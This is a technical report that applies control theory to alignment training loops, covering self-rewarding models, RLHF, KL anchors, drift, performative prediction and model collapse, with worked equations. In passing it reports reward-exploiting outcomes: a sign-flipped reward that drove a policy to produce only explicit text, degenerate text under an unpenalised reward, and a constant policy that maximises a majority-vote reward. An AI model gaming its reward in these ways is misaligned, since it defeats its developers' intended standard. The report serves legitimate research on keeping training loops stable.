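# Stability of alignment training loops without a fixed external reference

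## Training loops whose reference moves with the model

In alignment training, developers shape how an AI language model behaves, for instance whether it follows instructions or refuses a dangerous request. Traditionally, this has depended on people, who write sample answers or compare the model's answers. That work is slow and costly, so developers now use models for part of it. A model can write its own training examples, grade its own answers or supply the data that trains its successor. Each of these is a feedback loop. In one pass through the loop, called a round, the model produces data or grades, and training on them produces the next model.

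Every round introduces small errors, and whether the loop is stable depends on how later rounds change them. Errors can die out if stored human data or fresh human judgments keep pulling the model toward the same standard. But if the correcting signal comes from the model itself, it changes with the model, so an error in the model can become an error in the standard. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, provides terms and some mathematics for working out when such a loop settles, drifts or diverges.

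### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a loop of this kind. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 question-and-answer examples written by people. They added 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, drafted by a model and kept only if their rankings agreed with human rankings. Human-made material from before the loop begins is called seed data.

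In each round, the model wrote four candidate answers to each new prompt, then scored them from 0 to 5 under written instructions that awarded points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. Because the scores varied from one attempt to the next, each candidate's final score was the average of three. The best and worst candidates formed a pair, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The resulting model wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

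Suppose that during the second round the model starts to score long answers slightly above equally good short ones. Long answers then win more pairs, and training on those pairs makes the next model's answers longer. It may also change the next model's grading, since the model uses the same weights to answer and to grade. Neither the scores nor the training pairs would reveal the shift, because the shifted grader produces the scores and the pairs record only which answer won. The average score might even go up. Detecting the shift requires a comparison with something the model did not produce. Yuan and colleagues checked the model's grades against human rankings that they had kept out of training. The results did not feed back into the loop, so a bad result would have alerted the researchers without changing the training.

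### The working parts of post-training

Post-training is all the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. Given the prompt "Is a tomato a fruit?", a policy might assign probability 0.7 to answers that say yes and 0.3 to the rest, and training changes those probabilities.

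In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, a grader scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or a model. People are too slow to score the millions of responses a training run can use, so developers usually fit a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. Given two summaries of an article, a good reward model scores the one most readers would choose higher.

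In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, which the policy learned to imitate. They then ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the policy was trained against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The second and third steps can be repeated using new rankings of the latest policy's outputs, although in practice most rankings came from early policies.

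A policy that chases a reward model too hard ends up in places where the reward model is wrong. The usual restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ, on a prompt x, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's, averaged over the responses that the policy gives. It is zero when the two are identical. If the reference splits evenly between "yes" and "no" and the policy says "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

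Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted this penalty from the reward-model score r, with a weight β:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y|x)-\log \rho(y|x)\bigr].$$

The difference of logarithms in the brackets, averaged over the policy's responses, is the KL divergence.

The reference model ρ was the language model from before reinforcement learning, and it stayed the same throughout training. Without the penalty for diverging from ρ, a policy trained on a task that rewarded cheerful prose produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

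The last ingredient is self-generated training data. A model might write a thousand summaries, and its successor might learn from them as if people had written them. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) formally describes a loop that draws an output from the model, adds it to the dataset, retrains the model, and repeats. The original data stay in the dataset, but their share falls. If the dataset starts with a thousand human texts, they make up a tenth of it once the model has added nine thousand of its own.

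### Feedback control and the thermostat

A control textbook hosted by Caltech defines feedback as a connection between two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. A thermostat and a room are one example. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois use the thermostat to name the parts of a feedback loop. The room is the plant, or the system being controlled, and a thermometer is the sensor. The temperature the owner chooses, say 20 degrees, is the reference or setpoint, and the gap between it and the thermometer reading is the error. A controller turns the error into a command for the actuator, here the heater. Open doors and cold nights are disturbances, and the thermostat handles them without predicting when they will occur.

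A thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature because its feedback is negative, which means the response opposes the deviation. It heats the room at 18 degrees but not at 22. Positive feedback enlarges the deviation, as when somebody wires the heater backwards so that it runs hardest in a room that is already hot.

In control theory terms, the policy in a training loop is the plant and the grader is the sensor. The training algorithm is the controller, and its weight updates are the actuator. Sampling noise and mislabelled examples are disturbances. The setpoint is the behaviour the developers want, to the extent that labels, tests or written rules express it.

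A reward alone has no setpoint, since a higher score is always better, so a policy that maximises it keeps moving in the same direction. The KL penalty acts as an anchor, pulling the model back toward a chosen reference policy ρ. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy at which reward and penalty balance as proportional to ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses. A large β keeps this balance point near ρ, and a small β lets it move away.

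The same experiments also used a controller to adjust β. Runs with equal β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference ρ, which made them hard to compare, so the researchers chose a target KL divergence and let β vary. At each step the program measured the divergence, computed its relative error from the target, clipped that error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 10 nats, a divergence of 11 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1 percent. A divergence of 15 gives an error of 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. The controller keeps the policy about 10 nats from ρ whether the policy's writing has become better or worse.

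Ziegler and colleagues also reversed the feedback in a training loop by accident, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The human labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low. Their low ratings now encouraged it, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after the run had finished. The loop had moved the policy away from the labellers' standard, even though that standard was sound throughout.

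Self-grading creates a different fault, in which the sensor is part of the system being controlled. It is like a thermometer that recalibrates itself every night so that the current temperature reads 20. The room can lose a degree a day while the display stays steady, and the controller does nothing because it registers no error.

### What counts as a fixed external reference

A fixed external reference is a training signal whose content does not depend on the current model. Stored human data and fresh human judgments both qualify. The held-out rankings of Yuan and colleagues do not, because they measured the model's grading but were not used to correct it.

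*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) separates the effect of training on AI output from the effect of letting the source of that output change with the model. It studies a 125-million-parameter model that keeps updating its weights while in use, and compares versions that learned from different text, on eight books with five random seeds each. Without any updates, the model's prediction loss on clean text was about 3.7. Learning from its own live output raised the loss to 6.5, while learning from the output of a frozen copy raised it by only 0.07 and learning from real text lowered it by 0.35. Synthetic data as such cannot account for the damage, because the frozen copy's text was synthetic too. The distance the weights moved cannot account for it either, because they moved farther when the model learned from the frozen copy or from real text. The experiment measured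 next-word prediction in a very small model and did not test values or safety.

Common training loops differ in how much they hold still.

| Source of the training signal | What stays fixed between rounds | What can move |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels gathered anew each round | The instructions and, roughly, the labellers' judgment | The answers they see, and their habits |
| A frozen reward model | The scoring rule | The answers it scores, which may leave the range it learned from |
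| Program tests or known answers | The test | The ways in which answers pass it |
| A written constitution, applied by the current model | The text | The interpretation |
| The model's own votes or scores | At most the prompts | The standard itself |

A fixed reference can still be inaccurate. A frozen reward model applies the same rule throughout training, but it learned that rule from the outputs of an earlier policy. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also tried retraining the reward model 19 times during a run, using new labels for samples from the current policy. This helped on summarization, but on simpler style tasks, labellers showed almost no preference between the two methods.

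Human labels can also be consistent but wrong. On one summarization dataset of news articles, the trained policy copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84 percent of cases. The researchers suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The loop converged on what the labellers rewarded, which was fairly different from what the researchers had wanted.

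Program tests are a more stable reference. For example, a checker that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution will judge a given answer the same way in every round, however much the model has changed. But most of what people want from an assistant has no known solution to compare against.

A written constitution is a less clear case. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to be less harmful without human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, and a model criticised and revised its own answers using them. In a later stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle. A preference model, which serves as the reward model, then learned harmlessness from those choices and helpfulness from human labels. Crowdworkers judged the trained models' harmlessness, so the experiment did measure a safety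 property.

Anthropic has Claude use its current constitution to construct training data and rank possible responses, and can train later versions of Claude on the results. The constitution's text can stay the same from one generation to the next while the model interpreting it changes. If a later model came to regard every refusal as harmless, it would produce different labels from the same sentence about avoiding harm. The text also depends to some extent on the models, since Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for input on it, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits several Claude models among its contributors.

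In the last row of the table, the standard is the model's own output. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every response that agreed with it. If 20 of the 32 responses give 12 and the true answer is 14, those 20 wrong responses earn the reward. The researchers point out that a policy giving the same response to every problem would earn the maximum reward.

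### A matter of degree

Few real loops fit a single row. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues kept several things fixed, although it seems to belong in the last row. The model learned to answer and to grade from human seed data, and a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. The researchers used verdicts from Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop each training run. Each of these adds some outside information to the result, but none corrects the grades round by round. Further layers of self-assessment do not necessarily add outside information. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a variant called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. This can improve the grader, but the same model still writes the answers, grades them, and assesses those grades.

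The reference can also depend on the model in loops where it appears to be external. In an early version of their work, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training because people adjusted to whatever the changing policy was showing them. Asking labellers which of several answers is best avoids part of this problem, since a comparison needs no absolute scale, but it cannot show whether all the answers have become worse together.

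At the far end lies a loop with nothing outside it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a stylised version in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model already gives it, and in which the current model is also the reference policy for the KL penalty. Both terms of the training objective then move in every round. Putting these choices into the balance formula given earlier shows what an ideal update does:

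$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β equal to 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A model that starts at 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for another moves to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96 for the first, whether that answer is right or wrong. This is positive feedback on the model's initial preference. The KL penalty slows each step but doesn't pull the model back to where it began, because the reference moves with the model. Fu and colleagues attribute the success of self-rewarding to this growing consistency, which may well help a model whose favoured answers are mostly good.

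### Earlier uses of control theory

Marchi and colleagues apply tools from dynamical and control systems to models that learn from their own output. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research makes too little use of formal control theory. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) approaches self-improving agents through cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and organisms, and lists criteria for convergence among the open problems. In related work, *SAHOO* (2026) requires a "goal drift index" to stay below a threshold in every cycle of self-improvement, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats real data as a signal that stays stable while a model influences its own training.

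Papers on these loops study different setups in different vocabularies, and much of the relevant evidence comes from machine-learning experiments in papers that don't mention control theory. This report therefore combines separate results into a new synthesis, which sorts loops by what stays fixed and uses one set of control terms for self-generated data, self-grading and KL penalties. None of the works named above proposes it in this form.

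## A simple model of gain, drift and anchoring

Whether a training loop corrects its errors or compounds them depends mainly on the factor by which one round multiplies a small deviation. Suppose a model's answers should be as long as human reference answers, and let x(t) be the excess in round t as a fraction of the reference length. At x = 0.1 the answers are 10 percent too long. Length stands in here for any trait with a scale, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests. A simple model of the loop is

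$$x(t+1)=(1-k)\,g\,x(t)+b+w(t).$$

The unanchored gain g describes what a round of training does to a deviation that already exists. If answers that are 10 percent too long produce a successor whose answers are 11 percent too long, g is 1.1. The anchor strength k, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that deviation which the anchor removes. The bias b pushes in the same direction every round, as a grader with a slight taste for long answers would. The noise w(t) averages zero and comes from sources such as sampling. The loop gain is a = (1−k)g. (SAHOO uses a similar recurrence.)

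Applying the rule t times gives

$$x(t)=a^t x(0)+b\,(1+a+\dots+a^{t-1})+\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}a^{\,t-1-j}\,w(j).$$

The initial deviation x(0) dies out only if the powers of a shrink to zero. For positive g, that means

$$(1-k)\,g<1.$$

Under this condition the bias terms form a geometric series with a finite sum. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and ignoring noise gives the same result, the steady offset

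$$x^*=\frac{b}{1-(1-k)g}.$$

Let the noise terms w(t) be independent, each with standard deviation σ. Each round multiplies the existing variance by a² and adds σ², so the variance V settles where V = a²V + σ². The steady noise level is therefore σ/√(1−a²).

The loop can stay bounded even if the bias varies. *Stability and self-optimality of the self-tuning regulator* (Ramponi, 2021) states that in a scalar system with a gain between 0 and 1, any bounded input produces a bounded response.

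### Settling, drifting and running away

Let b be 0.02, so that each round adds 2 percent of the reference length, and let σ be 0.05. These values are illustrative. The loop starts at zero deviation.

| Loop | Loop gain | Deviation due to bias after 20 rounds | Later behaviour | Standard deviation of noise after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9, no anchor | 0.90 | 0.18 | Settles at 0.20 | 0.11 |
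| g = 1, no anchor | 1.00 | 0.40 | Grows by 0.02 a round | 0.22 |
| g = 1.1, no anchor | 1.10 | 1.15 | Grows exponentially | 0.73 |
| g = 1.1, k = 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.15 | Settles at 0.17 | 0.10 |

With a gain below one, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total error settles at the steady offset. The loop is stable, but in the first row the answers stay 20 percent too long because the bias keeps adding new error.

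At a gain of exactly one, past errors do not shrink. After t rounds, the bias has added up to bt and the noise to σ√t. This accumulation is called integral drift. Since √t grows more slowly than t, noise can hide the bias at first. In this example the two are equal after (σ/b)² rounds, or about six, so drift in a shorter run could easily look like harmless fluctuation.

When the gain g is above one, each error grows after it enters the loop. The accumulated bias after t rounds is b(gᵗ−1)/(g−1). At g = 1.1, an existing deviation doubles about every seven rounds. The difference from integral drift is modest at first, with an accumulated bias of 0.32 after ten rounds compared with 0.20, but by round 20 the answers are more than twice the reference length.

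An anchor with k = 0.2 reduces the gain from 1.1 to 0.88, and the offset becomes 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. The loop is stable only if k exceeds 1 − 1/g, about 0.09, but an anchor just above that threshold still leaves a large offset. With k = 0.1, the loop gain is 0.99 and the answers settle at three times the reference length, an offset of 2. Keeping the offset below 0.1 requires a k of at least 0.27.

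### A measured loop near a gain of one

A model that trains on exact samples of its own output should, on average, stay where it is. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the reason. The expected training gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

In the recurrence, this is a gain of one with no bias. Noise can still accumulate because the argument applies only to the average update.

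They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. In the standard loop, entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next word, fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, so each round's value was about 0.795 times the previous one. That loop departed from the ideal conditions in two ways: it trained on each answer twice, and its sampling method left out unlikely words. When they corrected both, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.296 nats, though they ran this version with only one random seed.

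Because the factor of 0.795 is below one and multiplies the entropy itself, the loop converges on zero entropy, or complete certainty. On a logarithmic scale, the same figures describe a constant bias of about −0.23 a round at a gain of one. A gain below one is desirable only when x measures the distance from the behaviour that developers want.

### An anchor in the wrong place

Human reference answers can themselves be too long. If they exceed the desired length by a fraction c, the anchor pulls toward c instead of zero, and the recurrence and its steady offset become

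$$x(t+1)=(1-k)\,g\,x(t)+kc+b+w(t),\qquad x^*=\frac{kc+b}{1-(1-k)g}.$$

With c = 0.1, g = 1.1 and k = 0.2, the misplaced anchor contributes 0.02 a round, the same as the bias. This produces an offset of about 0.17 on its own and about 0.33 together with the bias. The setpoint error grows from 0.1 to 0.17 because training amplifies the deviation between pulls. At g = 1 it would stay at 0.1. Strengthening the anchor doesn't fix this, since even at k = 1 the model ends up at the wrong setpoint.

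Sumit and colleagues found something similar when they replaced half of each round's self-generated answers with reference answers from the datasets. They measured the model's mean confidence minus its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, after calibrating the starting model so that the two roughly matched. After five rounds, the model was overconfident by 0.049 with the standard loop and underconfident by 0.190 with reference answers. Accuracy was almost identical, at 0.567 and 0.569. The reference answers may have pulled confidence toward a level well below the calibrated start. The experiment did not test values or safety.

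An anchor can also be designed to shift a loop's resting point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* considers a video platform that predicts watch time and shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. Each new prediction is then α times the video's true quality plus the feedback strength g times the old prediction. A penalty on large predictions, with weight δ, divides both terms by 1+δ. This penalty is an anchor at zero with strength k = δ/(1+δ). If g is 1.1, δ must exceed 0.1 for the loop to settle, so k must again exceed about 0.09.

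Suppose instead that quality makes up a tenth of the signal and the old prediction nine tenths. Without a penalty, retraining settles at the true quality. A penalty of δ = 0.1 speeds up convergence but halves every prediction. This does no harm if the platform only needs to rank videos, because their order stays the same. The halving would matter for a trait whose level is important, such as how often a model refuses. At a feedback strength of exactly one, the unpenalised loop has no resting point.

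### An anchor that moves with the model

Some methods penalise distance from the previous round's model. The anchor then pulls toward x(t), and the recurrence becomes

$$x(t+1)=(1-k)\,g\,x(t)+k\,x(t)+b+w(t)=\bigl[1+(1-k)(g-1)\bigr]x(t)+b+w(t).$$

At g = 1 the bracket equals 1 for every k, so the deviation still reaches 0.40 after 20 rounds. If the anchor also restrains the new bias, b shrinks to (1−k)b. With k = 0.2, the total after 20 rounds is 0.32, so drift slows but continues. At g = 1.1 the same anchor lowers the loop gain only to 1.08, and no k below 1 brings it under 1.

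Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman (2026), in *DeCoDrift*, combine both kinds of anchor in an image-processing loop. A program outlines an object in an image, and that outline guides its next attempt. The researchers average each new prompt with the first one, at weight λₐ, and with the previous one, at weight λₛ. If the original loop has gain ρ, the new gain is at most

$$\frac{\rho+\lambda_s}{1+\lambda_a+\lambda_s}.$$

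Assuming ρ is about 1, a λₐ of 0.4 and a weight of 0.3 on the anchor to the previous prompt give a bound of 1.3/1.7, or about 0.76. Setting λₐ to zero leaves only the anchor to the previous prompt and raises the bound to 1.3/1.3 = 1.

In their tests, smoothing over earlier steps alone did not reduce how far the program's attention drifted from where it began. Adding the pull toward both the first and the previous prompt cut that drift from 0.154 to 0.126. The program's weights never changed, so this is evidence about feedback loops in general and only indirectly about training. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) reports a related result for simple word-sequence models that learn from their own text. The fraction of text replaced each round determines how fast these models drift but not where they end up.

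### Several traits at once

A language model has many traits, and a round of training can turn an error in one into an error in another. Let x now be a list of deviations. A matrix J, the Jacobian, takes the place of g. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in trait i next round for a small change in trait j now. The loop becomes

$$x(t+1)=(1-k)\,J\,x(t)+b+w(t).$$

Certain combinations of traits, called eigenvectors, keep their proportions from one round to the next, and J multiplies each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The largest absolute eigenvalue is the spectral radius, ρ(J). The stability condition is now (1−k)ρ(J) < 1, and the steady offset is (I − (1−k)J)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. A system is unstable if even one eigenvalue of its matrix is above one in magnitude, according to a theorem in lecture slides by Gajic.

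Suppose a model both writes and grades its answers, as in the self-rewarding loop. Let the first trait be excess answer length and the second the grader's excess preference for length. On its own each shrinks to 0.9 of its value in a round, but each also passes on 0.2 of its value to the other:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.2&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each error would fade on its own, but the coupled system has eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.7, so an equal error in both traits grows by 10 percent a round. An anchor with k = 0.2 on both traits lowers the spectral radius to 0.88, and the errors fade. If the anchor acts only on the answers and not on the grading, the spectral radius is still about 1.01, and the errors grow slowly.

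The deviation along an unstable direction can also start out too small to notice. Suppose one trait has a gain of 0.8 and a starting deviation of 0.5, and a second, unconnected trait has a gain of 1.1 and a starting deviation of 0.01. The combined size of the deviations falls to about 0.06 in the first ten rounds, which looks like steady improvement. By round 50 the second deviation alone exceeds 1.

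Real loops also change over time, because a new model may respond differently to the same training. Tabib and colleagues state that their loop is stable if the spectral radius is below one at every step, but Ramponi notes that this is not enough in general when the matrix varies. For example, odd rounds might turn an error in the first trait into twice that error in the second and erase everything else, while even rounds do the same from the second trait to the first. Both matrices have a spectral radius of zero, and applying either one twice in a row would remove all errors. Alternating them, however, quadruples an error in the first trait every two rounds. A safer condition is that no round can enlarge any deviation, with size measured the same way in every round.

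### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains on the outcome, its new model learns from data that the previous model helped create. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step loop in which developers fit a model and its deployment then shifts the data.

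Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining chooses the parameters that minimise the expected loss ℓ on the data from the previous model:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Such a model is a fixed point of the loop, like the steady offset x*.

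Their main theorem bounds the gain by εL/γ, where the sensitivity ε limits how far the data move for a given change in the model, L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is the loss function's minimum curvature. If εL/γ is below one, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. With finite samples and a somewhat stricter condition, retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of that point with high probability, much as the noisy recurrence does.

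One of their examples reduces to the recurrence exactly. A model predicts a coin whose bias depends partly on a known feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's own parameter θ, with strength ε. The best fit to the latest data is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mu+\varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a model whose parameter starts at zero moves to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.2625, approaching the stable point μ/(1−ε), or about 0.267. The parameter with the lowest loss on the data it produces is μ/(1−2ε) = 0.4, where the expected squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. The error is lower at 0.4 because the model makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A performatively stable model therefore may not have the lowest loss or lead to an outcome that anyone would want.

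Retraining can also overcorrect. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In the linear recurrence, a negative gain has a similar effect, and the swings grow if the gain is below −1. Late corrections can also cause oscillation.

The researchers simulated a bank scoring loan applicants who adjusted features such as their number of credit lines to look safer, and measured prediction loss and accuracy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only slightly, and failed to converge when they changed them a lot. A slower version, taking one gradient step per round, also converged for small responses, although none of the tested response strengths met the theorem's condition for convergence. A loop that fails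 to meet one of the conditions may therefore still be stable.

Some of the mathematics of performative prediction, which usually concerns people reacting to a model, also applies to a model that generates its own training data. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison and proves local stability by keeping the norm of the Jacobian below one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) combines the two settings. In it, a model's outputs change what users prefer, and those preferences determine which outputs are used in the next round of training.

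Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, derive a condition for a language model that trains on its own successful attempts at a task, mixed with a fixed share ρ of older examples:

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{fit}}\,L_{\text{collect}}<1.$$

L_fit bounds how much the trained model changes when its data change, and L_collect bounds how much the next data change when the model changes. Their product corresponds to g, and ρ corresponds to k. If q is the whole left-hand side and each round adds an error of at most η, the long-run distance from the fixed point is at most η/(1−q), which has the same form as the steady offset. The paper's model trains on the three latest batches of data, so the guaranteed shrinkage applies once every three rounds.

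### What the linear model leaves out

A straight-line approximation works near one point, and a quantity with limits cannot grow exponentially for long. In the self-rewarding loop of Fu and colleagues with β equal to 1, each round doubles the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so the gain on that scale is 2 in every round. But the probability of the favoured answer can barely grow once it nears 1, a flattening called saturation.

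The same loop has several equilibria. A model that gives each answer a probability of exactly 0.5 stays there, but even the slightest preference for one answer moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1. Near either extreme the gain in probability is close to zero, so the loop looks extremely stable whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. A linear analysis at the end of training would not show that a small difference at the start decided the outcome.

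Applying the model to a real run also requires estimating g. In the ideal case, two successive updates are enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that the second change divided by the first gives the loop gain. If x moves from 0 to 0.020 and then to 0.0376, the changes are 0.020 and 0.0176, and their ratio is 0.88.

The method fails if the loop changes between rounds. Suppose the true gain is 1 and the bias falls from 0.020 to 0.015. The ratio is then 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the loop is stable. Noise also makes the estimate harder, since fluctuations of 0.05 would hide changes of 0.02. The estimate should be easier when the model stays fixed and only its output goes round the loop. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) keeps the model fixed, repeatedly feeds its output back in, and records how quickly the distance from the original sample levels off and at what value.

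Ng and Dodgson looked for contraction in actual training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to delete disposable files without touching protected ones, and compared pairs of runs that began with the same data. In each pair, one run used a single training objective throughout, and the other switched to that objective in round 3. If the loop's gain were below one, the two runs' stored training data should have grown more alike after the switch. Instead, the average distance between them rose from 0.561 to 0.590 after three rounds and 0.628 after six, and it rose in all three pairs.

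By then the two groups succeeded almost equally often, on 85.5 and 85.8 percent of test tasks. The growing distance doesn't prove that the gain was above one, because each round used a finite sample and the proportions of old and new data varied. Ng and Dodgson conclude that their measurements don't determine the contraction factor. They propose testing it more directly by slightly altering the stored data of one run, continuing the altered and unaltered versions under the same objective, and measuring whether the difference fades.

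## Training on the model's own samples

In the simplest loop to analyse, a model generates samples, the next model learns from them, and the cycle repeats without a grader. Suppose the model is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each round draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits the next curve to them, using the usual unbiased estimate of the variance. The expected standard deviation falls by about 0.25 percent a round, or about 22 percent over 100 rounds, although no step selects for a narrower curve.

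Sampling error alone causes this. The variance estimate is right on average, so the expected variance never changes. But each round multiplies the previous variance by a random factor that averages one, and rises and falls of equal percentage don't cancel out. A 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall, for example, leaves 99 percent of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average unchanged. After 100 rounds, the median run has lost about 40 percent of its standard deviation.

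Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved a bound on how long the spread can last. If each round draws n samples, the probability that more than a fraction r of the original standard deviation remains after k rounds is at most

$$\frac{e^{-k/(4n-1)}}{r}.$$

With 100 samples a round, the spread is at least 95 percent likely to be below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 rounds. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of samples per round, so the spread shrinks very slowly when each round uses many samples.

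The mean drifts too. Each new mean differs from the previous one by about a tenth of the current standard deviation, and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 rounds, the mean's typical (root-mean-square) distance from its starting point equals the original standard deviation. This is integral drift at a loop gain of one. The steps shrink along with the spread, so the mean eventually settles at a value determined only by chance.

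Rare items disappear first. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that stores only word frequencies. If a word fails to appear in one round's sample, its probability becomes zero and it cannot return. By their formula, a word that occurs five times in the original data has about a 58 percent chance of surviving ten rounds and a 9 percent chance of surviving a hundred. For a word that occurs fifty times, the chances are over 99 percent for ten rounds and about 62 percent for a hundred. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this kind of loss and also for loss of accuracy.

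### Sampling temperature as loop gain

Developers often sample from a language model at a temperature T other than 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In a training loop, the next model learns these altered probabilities, and sampling from it alters them again.

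Take a model with two possible outputs, and let each round's samples replace all the earlier data. If p is the probability of the first output, its log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), which is zero at an even split. Ignoring sampling noise, each round gives

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The loop gain on this scale is 1/T. At T = 0.9, the gain is about 1.11, and a 60/40 split becomes about 76/24 after 10 rounds and 97/3 after 20. At T = 1.1, the gain is about 0.91, and the split approaches 50/50 whatever the original data contained.

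Marchi and colleagues analysed the same effect when new samples join the old data instead of replacing them. Let θ(k) list the share of each possible output in a dataset of k items, and let τ(θ) be those shares after the temperature adjustment. Adding one new sample gives

$$\theta(k+1)=\theta(k)+\frac{1}{k+1}\Bigl[\tau(\theta(k))-\theta(k)+\varepsilon(k)+u(k+1)\Bigr].$$

The difference τ(θ) − θ is the shift caused by temperature. The sampling noise u has mean zero, and ε arises because the trained model does not reproduce its dataset exactly. The factor 1/(k+1) shrinks as the dataset grows because each new item changes a larger dataset less.

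The analysis assumes a finite list of outputs, a temperature adjustment that keeps their ranking, and a model that always matches the shares in its data to within a fixed error δ. Marchi and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy may be unrealistic for every output when there are very many, and suggest applying the results to broad categories of output instead.

Their three theorems cover the three temperature ranges:

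- At T = 1, the push disappears. The expected shares change only through the accumulated error ε. If that error averages zero, the total drift stays finite, and it is smaller when the original dataset is larger. Marchi and colleagues compare the loop to a marginally stable system, which corresponds to a loop gain of one. An arbitrarily small persistent error can destabilise it.
- At T above 1, the outputs divide into some that the model almost never produces and others that it produces almost equally often. The first group exists because an output with zero probability stays at zero, and small training errors can hold others close to it.
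- At T below 1, most outputs become very rare. As δ approaches zero, a single output takes over from almost every starting point.

The proofs for the second and third cases use the gap between the largest and smallest shares within a group of outputs. A high temperature always narrows this gap, and a low temperature always widens it. Control engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function and use it to show where a system ends up without solving its equations.

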